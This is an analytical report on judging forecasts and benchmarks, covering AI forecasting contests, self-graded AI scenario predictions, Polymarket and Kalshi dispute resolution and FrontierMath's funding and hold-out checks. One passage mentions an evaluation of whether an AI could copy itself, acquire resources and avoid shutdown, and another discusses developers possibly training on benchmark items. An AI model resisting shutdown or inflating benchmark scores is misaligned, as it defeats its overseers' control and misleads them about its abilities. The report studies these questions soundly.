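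Two Metaculus competitions in 2026 pointed to different conclusions about whether AI or people forecast better. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four professionals also ranked above every individual bot. The competitions had different human entrants as well as different questions, so the questions may explain only part of the contrast. The professionals' lead also depended heavily on which bots were counted, and it grew to 12.08 points when Wilson treated all 274 bots as a team.

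Metaculus lets users propose questions, and its staff decide which to publish. Users can also influence the pool of published questions by submitting many on subjects they know well. The approval checklist limits how a question is worded but not the mix of subjects.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and generates others by applying templates to datasets such as economic statistics and share prices. It then samples from the combined pool. Sampling makes it hard for a forecaster to favour particular questions, but the institute still chooses the sources, the templates and the balance between them. People who write questions on the source platforms also slightly influence the pool. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports the institute's July finding that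 AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on this benchmark. Its author works with an AI forecasting company.

Researchers have also automated the whole process. In one system, AI agents search the live web and propose questions, and separate checkers filter them for difficulty and for whether they can be settled. The system produced 1,499 questions. Whoever writes the instructions and filters influences the test, since no person picks the individual questions. If the checkers judge difficulty by which questions one company's model gets wrong, the test may favour that company's rivals. Questions written by one company's model may also suit that company's later models. An organiser can reduce both risks by fixing the filters before anyone enters and publishing the rejected questions along with the accepted ones.

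### Grading one's own forecasts

Few outsiders check old predictions, so forecasters do much of the grading themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual industry survey, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a score of 48%, or 57% if partial hits earn half credit. The report publishes both figures and a justification for every grade, so readers can disagree, but it chose the predictions as well as the grades.

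In their review of AI 2027, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They led with this figure, which weights each category of prediction equally, although the fifteen individual predictions have a more favorable mean of 75% and median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which they thought deserved less weight.

Choosing to grade by pace helps a forecaster who gets the direction right but the date wrong. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. A yes-or-no question would have recorded this as a miss, while a pace multiplier records it as slow progress. This resembles Tetlock's "off on timing" defence, except that the multiplier shows how far off the forecast was.

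The grade also depended on the baseline. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 0.66 times the pace predicted in the graph the authors originally shared. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model. A revised baseline lowered their grade on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI Futures Project (2026) explained in a reply to a reader that later evidence had reduced its estimate of this speedup for early 2025, so real progress during the year only raised it to the scenario's assumed starting level.

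Vaguer predictions gave the graders more freedom. They marked the claim that AI agents would struggle to get widespread usage as correct without citing a usage figure. They also admitted mistakes. For example, they had predicted that the top company would have a lead of 3 to 9 months, which they now put at 0 to 2 months. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, but raised the "MechaHitler" episode as a possible counterexample. Whether it counts depends on a footnote excluding behaviour that users had prompted, and they left the case undecided.

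Later evidence led Lifland and Kokotajlo to raise the overall estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. By November, Lifland and colleagues had concluded from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. Because they had published that figure, readers could see how wrong the model had been.

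In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI writer Benjamin Todd (2026) graded other people's forecasts as well as his own. He concluded that the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counted three of his own five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. One of those two predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. He also reported giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize-type mathematics problem by December 2027. He wrote that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

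Todd's comparison is strongest on the formal questions, because they came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He did not choose them, and others had answered them too. His informal predictions are weaker evidence, because he decided afterwards which numbers to take from an earlier article and judged "about three" to be on track. Some of the formal forecasts he counted as within range had deadlines that had not yet passed.

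Todd judges company leaders generously, writing that anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. By that standard, an event can take three times as long as predicted and still count in the forecaster's favor, while a contract with a six-month deadline would have paid the other side. Todd also calls AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts. A reader could easily mistake this for a second, independent grade, but he bases it on the 70% to 90% estimate, which came from the forecast's own authors.

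Even a grader with nothing at stake has to choose a cutoff date for results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a median survey forecast of 60% on OSWorld, a test of computer use, with an actual result of 66.3%. It later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error. A useful safeguard is to record in advance what evidence would reverse a verdict. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outsider's review of a well-known essay on AI's future, did this for each verdict after grading three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as open or too early to judge.

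### Criteria that opponents write together

Opponents have a reason to look for loopholes in each other's wording. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Turing left much of the procedure open, so the two men agreed on detailed rules. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. The rules also exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machines.

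These terms rule out a win based on a short chat with a careless judge. But a committee still chooses the judges and the human contestants, and a judge who knows the habits of current AI models will be much harder to fool than one who does not. The two men could settle the bet and still disagree on what a pass would prove about machine intelligence.

People who agree on the terms of a forecast may still need an outsider to clarify them later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a cultured meat dish for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", so an arbiter had to refine the terms when the outcome was already almost known.

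An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design together to find out where they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk with 22 participants and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One candidate was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

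The collaboration established which near-term evidence each side considered relevant, so neither could later dismiss it. Neither group moved much towards the other's view of the risk during the study, and the institute estimated that the answer to one of the best questions would close the gap by about one percentage point out of roughly 20. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about this century, and questions due by 2030 could settle only a little of it.

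### When the source fails

Precise wording does not help if the resolution source is late, wrong or open to pressure. The 2025 shutdown contract passed the clairvoyance test because its rules clearly tied the outcome to an announcement by the US Office of Personnel Management. Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025) reported in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* that traders had put the chance of the November 12 outcome as high as 97%. President Trump signed the funding bill that evening, but the agency's website did not change, and the price fell to 72% by 11 p.m. and to 1% at midnight. Polymarket had displayed a large banner telling traders to read the rules.

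A source may also never report the event. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* cites a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The question resolved to no, so forecasters who had correctly expected a launch scored worse than those who had expected the Pentagon not to confirm one.

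Someone who works at the source used to settle a question can change its record. In November 2025, Polymarket used a map from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, to settle a contract on whether Russia would capture an intersection in the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that the map showed a false Russian advance just before the contract resolved, which then disappeared. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), the institute called the edit unauthorized and apologised, but did not mention betting.

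Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to gain as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute removed a researcher's name from its website the next day, and a source told the magazine that it had fired him. These reports do not establish that he had placed a bet. The contract relied on the institute's maps, although the institute had never agreed to this and has objected to anyone using them to settle wagers.

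Under the rules, a brief map error was enough to settle the question. Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21* (2025) gives the terms of a related contract, under which any red shading on the intersection before the deadline counted as capture, even if control was later lost. The institute now marks each day's map once it is final. A question writer could wait for that mark or require the same shading on two consecutive days.

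Bettors can put pressure on people who have no role in the market. On March 10, 2026, Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had struck open ground near Beit Shemesh. Traders had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the rules an intercepted missile did not count. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how strangers urged him to write that only interceptor fragments had fallen. One circulated a forged email in which he agreed to the correction. Another threatened his life, cited a loss of $900,000 and offered him money. A bettor also promised another journalist a share of the winnings for persuading Fabian.

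Fabian told an interviewer that he had at least considered revising the report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He left it unchanged and went to the police, and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved. The rules he quotes do not name his article as a source, but the bettors evidently thought that changing it could still affect the ruling. A question writer therefore does not necessarily protect the people who supply the evidence by leaving sources unnamed.

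a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* argues that relying on several independent sources gives people less reason to corrupt any one of them. But the rules then have to state which source prevails when they conflict. For example, traders had staked more than $6 million on the outcome of Venezuela's 2024 election. The government declared Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud, so the answer depended on whether official information or credible reporting took priority.

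Such failures affect a small share of markets. Astral Codex Ten estimates that Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi, a US rival, nearly five thousand. It regards most of the well-known disputes as honest ambiguity. The risk is greatest where a lot of money depends on a single report. When Protos' *Polymarket users try manipulate Israeli journalist with death threats, report* covered the missile contract in mid-March, two rulings had favored yes and traders were waiting for a final vote.

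## Ruling on disputed forecasts

The bettors who threatened Emanuel Fabian were trying to influence a ruling from outside. On Polymarket, people with money on a question can also vote on the answer. Careful wording prevents some disputes but not all, so whoever sets up a forecast has to decide who will rule, what that person could gain from the ruling and where the losing side can appeal.

### Four kinds of resolver

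| Resolver | Who can profit from the ruling | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| The question's author | The author, if they made the forecast or bet on it | None, unless a platform can overrule the author |
| Platform staff | The platform, by avoiding refunds, lawsuits or criticism of its wording | Usually to the same company |
| A named outside panel | Members who have bet, or who want the platform to hire them again | Only if the contract provides one |
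| Token holders | Voters who have bet, and anyone who pays them | None after the final vote |

Authors know best what they meant to ask, but they have a lot of freedom when they also grade the forecast, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did with AI 2027. Platform staff collect fees from both sides, so they rarely care whether the answer is yes or no, but they do care about the cost of reversing a payout, and they often wrote the disputed wording. Private bettors can name an outsider cheaply, as the two sides did when they chose Mowshowitz for the olympiad wager. A platform with thousands of markets would have to pay its panel, which gives the members a reason to please the platform.

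In a token vote, holders of a digital token decide the outcome, and those with more tokens have more votes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, compare this method with rulings by a platform's operator. An operator can correct both honest mistakes and manipulation, but must spend staff time on each case. Token holders can correct routine mistakes without the operator, but if someone gains control of the vote, no independent body can correct the ruling.

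### How Polymarket settles a question

Polymarket has sent its disputes since 2022 to UMA, a system of programs on a public blockchain whose token holders vote on contested facts. Polymarket's documentation describes the current procedure:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the whole bond.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the outcome becomes final.
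3. A first dispute cancels the proposal and starts a second round, with a new proposal and a new challenge period.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, the two sides present evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA token holders then vote for about 48 hours.
6. Shares in the winning outcome pay $1 each, and the others pay nothing.

A dispute that goes to a vote takes four to six days in total. Voters must first stake their tokens, or lock them up as security. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and an outcome needs 65% of the votes to win. UMA takes part of the stake of anyone who votes with the minority or fails to vote. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, adds that this procedure covers only Polymarket's international platform. Polymarket's own staff settle disputes on the US version.

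The bond makes careless proposals expensive. According to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*, a correct, undisputed proposal earns $2. Someone who risks $750 to earn $2 must be right 750 times out of 752, or 99.7% of the time, to break even. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found that 99.8% to 99.9% of first proposals on one of Polymarket's newer contract systems matched the final ruling from September to November 2025. This measures agreement with the ruling, which may itself have been wrong.

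Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about 1%, up to the end of November 2025. Only 253 of those disputes were against a replacement proposal, the step that leads to a binding vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports a slightly higher share of disputed proposals, about 1.5%. Many disputes are also easy to settle. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA voting records and found that in 54% of them the voters ruled only that the proposal came too early.

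Polymarket says that anyone can propose an outcome, but a few addresses make most of the proposals. In November 2025, one address made 45% of those on the newer system and the top five made 71%. UMA's software also lets a platform restrict proposals to an approved list, although Nechepurenko could not establish when Polymarket had used one. Disputes came from a wider group, with 39 addresses filing that month's 64 disputes. The $750 bond still discourages small traders, who may have much less than that at stake.

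Polymarket's staff keep some control by adding clarifications to a contract's rules after trading has begun. The company says these clarifications can't change the basic intent of a question. Nechepurenko found 1,549 of them on 1,350 questions, less than 1% of the total. Most came before anyone had proposed an answer, but roughly one in ten came between a proposal or reset and the final settlement, when staff could see which side the clarification would help.

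According to an analysis that Shepstone cites, UMA voters have never overruled a clarification. If so, a clarification that addresses the disputed point effectively decides the case. One contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, would sell any by May 31, 2026. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that traders on the "yes" side said a company filing confirmed that a sale had taken place before the deadline. On June 1, Polymarket added a clarification that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and UMA voters chose "no". Liu and colleagues cite a report that traders then sued Polymarket.

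Token holders may rule on fewer questions in future. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) describes a rebuilt system that can take outcomes from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources. Polymarket planned to use the system for new markets from November 2. Polymarket already uses Chainlink's data to settle contracts on short-term price movements, without a proposal or a vote.

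### How Kalshi settles a question

Kalshi names its resolution sources in contract terms that it files with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures and similar contracts. Its internal markets team then decides whether an outcome meets the terms. Traders can request a settlement, but the team does not have to grant it. If the outcome is unclear, an Outcome Review Committee drawn from Kalshi's board can make a binding decision. Under Rule 6.3(c), Kalshi can also settle a contract at its last traded price.

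Most settlements take only a few hours, but Shepstone found no independent appeal, arbitration process or ombudsman. In January 2026, Kalshi misjudged several contracts on how many games American football teams would win. Traders had bet that the San Francisco 49ers would win more than 10 games, and the team won 12, but Kalshi returned only their stakes. It paid them in full after a journalist's coverage drew more than a million views. In an earlier dispute over the size of the Oscars audience, Kalshi stood by its ruling despite traders' complaints that it had paid the wrong side.

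In a complaint against Kalshi, the Massachusetts attorney general objects that the company "writes the rules for the contract" and also determines the basis for settlement. The same objection applies to Polymarket's US platform. Kalshi has since set up an independent advisory committee as part of its market surveillance and advertised jobs for people to handle unusual cases. These steps could reduce mistakes, but they don't give a losing trader anyone outside the company to appeal to.

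### When a biased vote pays

Consider a UMA voter who holds shares in the disputed contract. Voting for an outcome they know to be false pays if

Δ × G > P + L

Here G is how much more their shares pay if the false outcome wins, and Δ is how much their vote raises the chance of that. P is the extra penalty they expect from voting falsely. L is the expected loss in the value of their UMA tokens, since a false ruling may damage trust in the system.

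UMA penalises the minority, whichever side is right. An honest voter therefore also pays a penalty if the false outcome wins. If F is the size of the penalty, and the false outcome has a chance q₀ of winning when this person votes honestly and q₁ when they vote falsely, then

P = F × (1 − q₀ − q₁)

A small voter might hold $5,000 in tokens, along with shares that pay $10,000 if the false outcome wins. If the penalty for voting for the losing outcome is 1% of the tokens, or $50, and this person's vote would raise the chance of the false outcome from 20% to 20.1%, a dishonest vote has an expected gain of $10 and an expected extra penalty of about $30, so the voter should vote honestly.

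A large voter has different incentives. Suppose they hold $2 million in tokens, plus shares that would pay $1 million if the false outcome won, and their vote raises the chance of that outcome from 20% to 50%. The expected gain is $300,000. A 1% penalty is $20,000, which makes the expected extra penalty $6,000. If a false ruling would cut the token's price by 5%, the expected loss on the tokens is another $30,000. Voting falsely is therefore worth $264,000 to this voter. The incentive would disappear if the penalty rose to 45% of the stake, or if a false ruling would cut the token's price by about half.

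These numbers are plausible for UMA. Shepstone puts the total market value of its tokens at about $44 million in February 2026, so $2 million would buy less than 5% of them. Those tokens would make up a larger share of the votes cast if many holders didn't vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on decentralized prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of votes and 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to win.

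The penalty can also push voters with no shares towards the wrong answer. If the false outcome has a 60% chance of winning however one small voter votes, that voter expects to lose 0.6F by voting honestly and 0.4F by voting falsely. An older report by the crypto news outlet DL News describes a conversation in which a token holder admitted voting against their own view of the facts. In 26 of the last 30 disputes the report examined, at least 95% of votes went to the winning side. Voters following the crowd would produce this pattern, but so would mostly easy disputes, which the many "too early" rulings suggest.

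A group could also try to take over a vote. Shepstone compares the roughly $22 million needed to buy half of all UMA tokens with the $330 million that traders had on Polymarket in January 2026. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because one false ruling captures only the money in one market and buying so many tokens would push up their price. Liu and colleagues more carefully compare each market separately. In 24 of 3,029 disputed markets, less than 1%, the money in the market exceeded 65% of the value of all staked tokens. They assume that attackers would lose the stake they voted with, but UMA has no procedure for taking it from a winning majority, so attacks on smaller markets could be profitable too.

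### What reporters found in 2026

Polymarket trades and UMA votes both leave public records on a blockchain, under wallet addresses instead of names. The Wall Street Journal used these records to match voters to bettors. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises the results, which appeared in May. At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract. The ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes. By May, more than 1,150 markets had gone to dispute in 2026, more than in all of 2025.

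*Polymarket's $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets' Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) cites a later Bloomberg report that nine wallets controlled more than half of the tokens used in dispute votes. That is close to the earlier count in *SoK*, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on Bloomberg's method.

The figures for conflicts of interest are probably too low, because a voter can bet from a wallet that nobody has linked to them. They also don't show how often a conflict changed the result. The one-in-five figure counts every dispute in which any voter had a stake, even a voter with too few votes to matter. Stronger evidence of bias would be that voters with shares supported their own side more often than voters without shares did in the same dispute. Even then, some traders may have bought their shares because they honestly thought the rules supported that side.

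Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" and said improvements were coming. The newsletter article *Strange Judges* quotes the company's terms of use, which state that it is not responsible for disputes over how contracts resolve. UMA relies mainly on a design in which buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote is supposed to cost more than the attacker could gain. This protects less against someone who already owns the tokens than against an outsider who has to buy them.

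UMA.rocks, a group within UMA's voting community, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on contracts while holding positions in them, and argued that the only alternative was voters who had no conflict of interest but were "morons". Traders often know a contract's rules and evidence better than anyone else, but they could present what they know in the debate before the vote and leave the ruling to others.

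### Bad wording or a biased ruling

A disputed ruling may stem from a badly worded question, though losing traders tend to call the ruling corrupt. One test is to give the rules and the evidence to several people who have no bets and haven't seen the prices or the vote. The wording is at fault if they disagree with one another, and the resolver is at fault if they agree on an answer that differs from the ruling.

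The ruling on a March 2025 contract was probably faulty. Traders had bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Liu and colleagues write that no qualifying agreement existed, but "yes" still won the vote. One large holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. Winning required 65%, so most of the winning votes must have come from other people, who may have had bets of their own or followed the largest voter. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented and issued no refunds.

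The contract on whether Ukraine's President Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit is harder to judge. In July 2025, a UMA vote reversed an initial "yes" to "no". Shepstone puts the trading volume at about $14 million, while The Defiant (2026) puts it at $237 million. The dispute was over whether his outfit counted as a suit, so a voter with money on "no" could have given the same reason for voting "no" as an honest voter with a strict idea of a suit. The vague wording was clearly at fault, and such wording gives biased voters an excuse. Bias is possible here, but the ruling alone can't show it.

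Traders disputed the outcome of the US–Iran contracts even though the contracts defined a "permanent peace deal". To qualify, an agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease. Traders had put more than $345 million into the contracts before the two countries announced an agreement in June 2026. The "yes" side cited public statements describing a permanent end to military operations. The "no" side replied that nobody had signed a final document and that part of the arrangement, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, was to last only 60 days. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, likewise describes the agreement as an interim one that might not qualify.

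People without bets might well have disagreed here too, so the dispute is not a sign of bias. But trading continued while the dispute was open, so UMA voters could buy shares in the outcome they were about to support. Better wording would not remove this risk, because it comes from the ruling procedure. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) points out that an observer also can't tell how much of the price reflects the expected ruling.

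Kalshi and Polymarket reached different results on whether the rapper Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl in February 2026. She appeared briefly in Bad Bunny's halftime show, dancing and apparently mouthing the lyrics, without a microphone. According to a comparison by the law firm Steptoe, Kalshi's rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing an instrument, while Polymarket counted her live presence as a performance. Polymarket's rules relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most of those reports said that she had performed.

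Polymarket therefore paid $1 for each "yes" share. Kalshi decided that it was unclear whether she had sung, and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". Both platforms had the same footage, and each ruling had a basis in the platform's own rules, so the difference comes mostly from how the rules were worded. But Kalshi's choice of a partial payout was discretionary, and a trader complained about it to the CFTC, seeking about $3,700. The partial payout also meant that anyone using the contract to score forecasts had no yes-or-no outcome.

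### Remedies and their costs

**Recusal.** A platform could bar anyone with a position from voting. It would have to identify the people behind the wallets, since a voter could otherwise bet from a second wallet. The rule could also exclude many of the most active voters, and if few neutral holders replaced them, the remaining votes would be even more concentrated.

**Position limits.** A platform could let voters keep small bets, with a cap based on the inequality above. By voting falsely, the large voter in the example expects to lose $36,000 through the penalty and the fall in the token's price, and can raise the chance of the false outcome by 30 percentage points. The false vote is therefore unprofitable if their shares would pay $120,000 or less ($36,000 divided by 0.3). The platform would have to estimate the loss and the change in probability for every dispute, and voters could still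 get around the cap by betting from a second wallet.

**Larger penalties.** Liu and colleagues propose holding a vote only when the stake needed to control it is worth at least as much as an attacker could gain. Anyone could then appeal the result to a trusted reviewer, who could take the stakes of those who voted falsely and use them to compensate traders. In their simulation, 99% of the markets that qualified needed no more than about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters, or $480 if checking the facts was expensive. The reviewer would not reverse the payout, and someone would have to choose the reviewer. The method also assumes each question has one correct answer, so it would have helped with the mineral deal but not with the suit.

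**Paid neutral panels.** Having three reviewers each spend four hours on a dispute at $100 an hour would cost $1,200. Reviewing 1,150 disputes would cost about $1.4 million, or roughly $635,000 if staff first removed the 54% that were merely too early. This is small compared with the sums at stake in the largest contracts. Independence is the harder problem, because a panel that depends on the platform for work has a conflict of interest like that of a credit rating agency paid by the issuers it rates. Polymarket also has a legal reason to avoid appointing a panel. Chepkova notes that handing disputes to outside token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that its offshore platform is beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction.

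AI models could do some of this work more cheaply. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes having language models read the rules and evidence and pass ambiguous cases to people. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tests models on past UMA disputes. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions might still hold shares, even though the model does not.

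If a resolver published the reasons for its ruling, readers could see which reading of the rules it had applied. Later question writers could then avoid the same ambiguity, and traders could check whether the resolver treats similar contracts alike. UMA publishes votes and Kalshi publishes its contract terms, but neither explains the ruling. Writing reasons takes time, and a platform may fear that traders who lost money will quote those reasons in court.

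**Refunds for unclear questions.** Suppose one trader bought "yes" at 40 cents and another bought "no" at 60 cents. A full refund returns those amounts. UMA voters can instead rule the answer unknown, which pays each side 50 cents. They did so in 68 of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues classified. A settlement like Kalshi's in the Cardi B case would pay the "yes" trader 26 cents and the "no" trader 74 cents. Only the refund leaves both traders where they started, but it is hard to carry out when shares have changed hands many times, because some earlier owners have already sold at a profit or a loss. Refunds also give the side that expects to lose a reason to argue that the question was unclear. The equivalent in a forecasting tournament is to drop the question from the scores, which could distort a ranking if organisers drop surprising outcomes more often than expected ones.

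Steptoe advises platforms to use careful wording and limit their own discretion over settlements. It also recommends user agreements that send disputes to individual arbitration and rule out class actions. These terms would give traders a formal procedure, but their stated purpose is to reduce the platform's exposure to lawsuits.

The CFTC has become more permissive under its new chairman, Michael Selig. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes the changes. In February, the agency withdrew a 2024 proposal that would have banned contracts on gaming. In March, it put about 40 questions to the public, including how platforms resolve outcomes. It then proposed new rules for deciding when a contract on terrorism, war, assassination, gaming or illegal activity is against the public interest. One factor would be weaknesses in how a platform settles the contract, although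 no single factor would be decisive. Comments closed on July 27, and the agency was still considering the proposal in late August.

Under the proposal, trading could start before the CFTC finished its review. The agency could ask an exchange to suspend the contract, but the exchange could refuse. Many disputes would also fall outside the rules. A contract on a US–Iran peace deal would probably count as involving war, but the rules apply only to platforms registered with the CFTC. A halftime appearance would probably not count as gaming, since the agency says a contract on attendance at a football game does not. As K&L Gates describes it, the proposal gives traders no appeal against a ruling. After the Cardi B complaint, the CFTC emphasised that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency does not write.

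## Building a benchmark with a developer's money or data

One person can write a forecast question in an afternoon, but a hard benchmark can take dozens of specialists and months of checking. The company that pays for this work may also have its own models tested on the benchmark. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, shows what a company can get in return for such funding.

### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

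On November 8, 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a mathematics benchmark of the same name from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to it. The problems typically take specialists hours or days to solve, and a program can check the answers. Epoch tested six leading models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Because the problems were unpublished, many readers assumed that no AI company could see them.

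OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owned them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms. Epoch had approached several possible funders before OpenAI provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor, which it requested before the November launch and received shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20.

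OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, when no earlier model had passed 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a footnote to the fifth version of its paper. The footnote did not mention ownership or access. Epoch confirmed OpenAI's access only in January 2025, after a contractor complained online.

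Many of the mathematicians did not know who was paying them. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (TechCrunch, 2025) quotes Carina Hong, a doctoral student who said six significant contributors had told her they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure they would have taken part if they had known. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, at first said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch later accepted more of the blame. The contract restricted public statements but did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

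Epoch ran its own test when OpenAI released o3 to the public. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) dates the results to April 18, 2025, and *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* (BusinessGhana) gives the score as about 10%. The December figure could still be accurate, since OpenAI had used a version of the model with more computing power than the one it released. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* (Epoch AI) adds that OpenAI may also have used a stronger harness, and that it had run an earlier set of 180 problems while Epoch ran 290. Because of these differences, Epoch's test could not show whether OpenAI's access to the problems had helped o3.

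### What a hold-out set can detect

A hold-out set is a more direct check. If a model does much better on items its developer has seen than on held-out items, the developer may have trained it on the items it saw. When OpenAI announced o3, Epoch was still preparing its hold-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the hold-out set.

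Suppose a benchmark has 300 items. A model solves 80% of the 250 its developer has seen and 66% of the 50 it has not. The gap is 14 points, but some gap would arise by chance, because another 50 items might have been easier or harder. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.80 × 0.20/250 + 0.66 × 0.34/50) ≈ 0.072

or about 7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 28 points.

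Most of this uncertainty comes from the 50 hidden items. Halving the standard error would take about 350 hidden items, more than the whole benchmark contains. With 50, a true gap of 5 points would be statistically significant about one time in nine. A small hold-out set can therefore reveal a large advantage, but the lack of a significant gap is only weak evidence against a modest one.

Epoch has published real comparisons of this kind. FrontierMath now has a main set, called Tiers 1–3, and a harder one called Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro did on each:

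| Problems | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions Epoch held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

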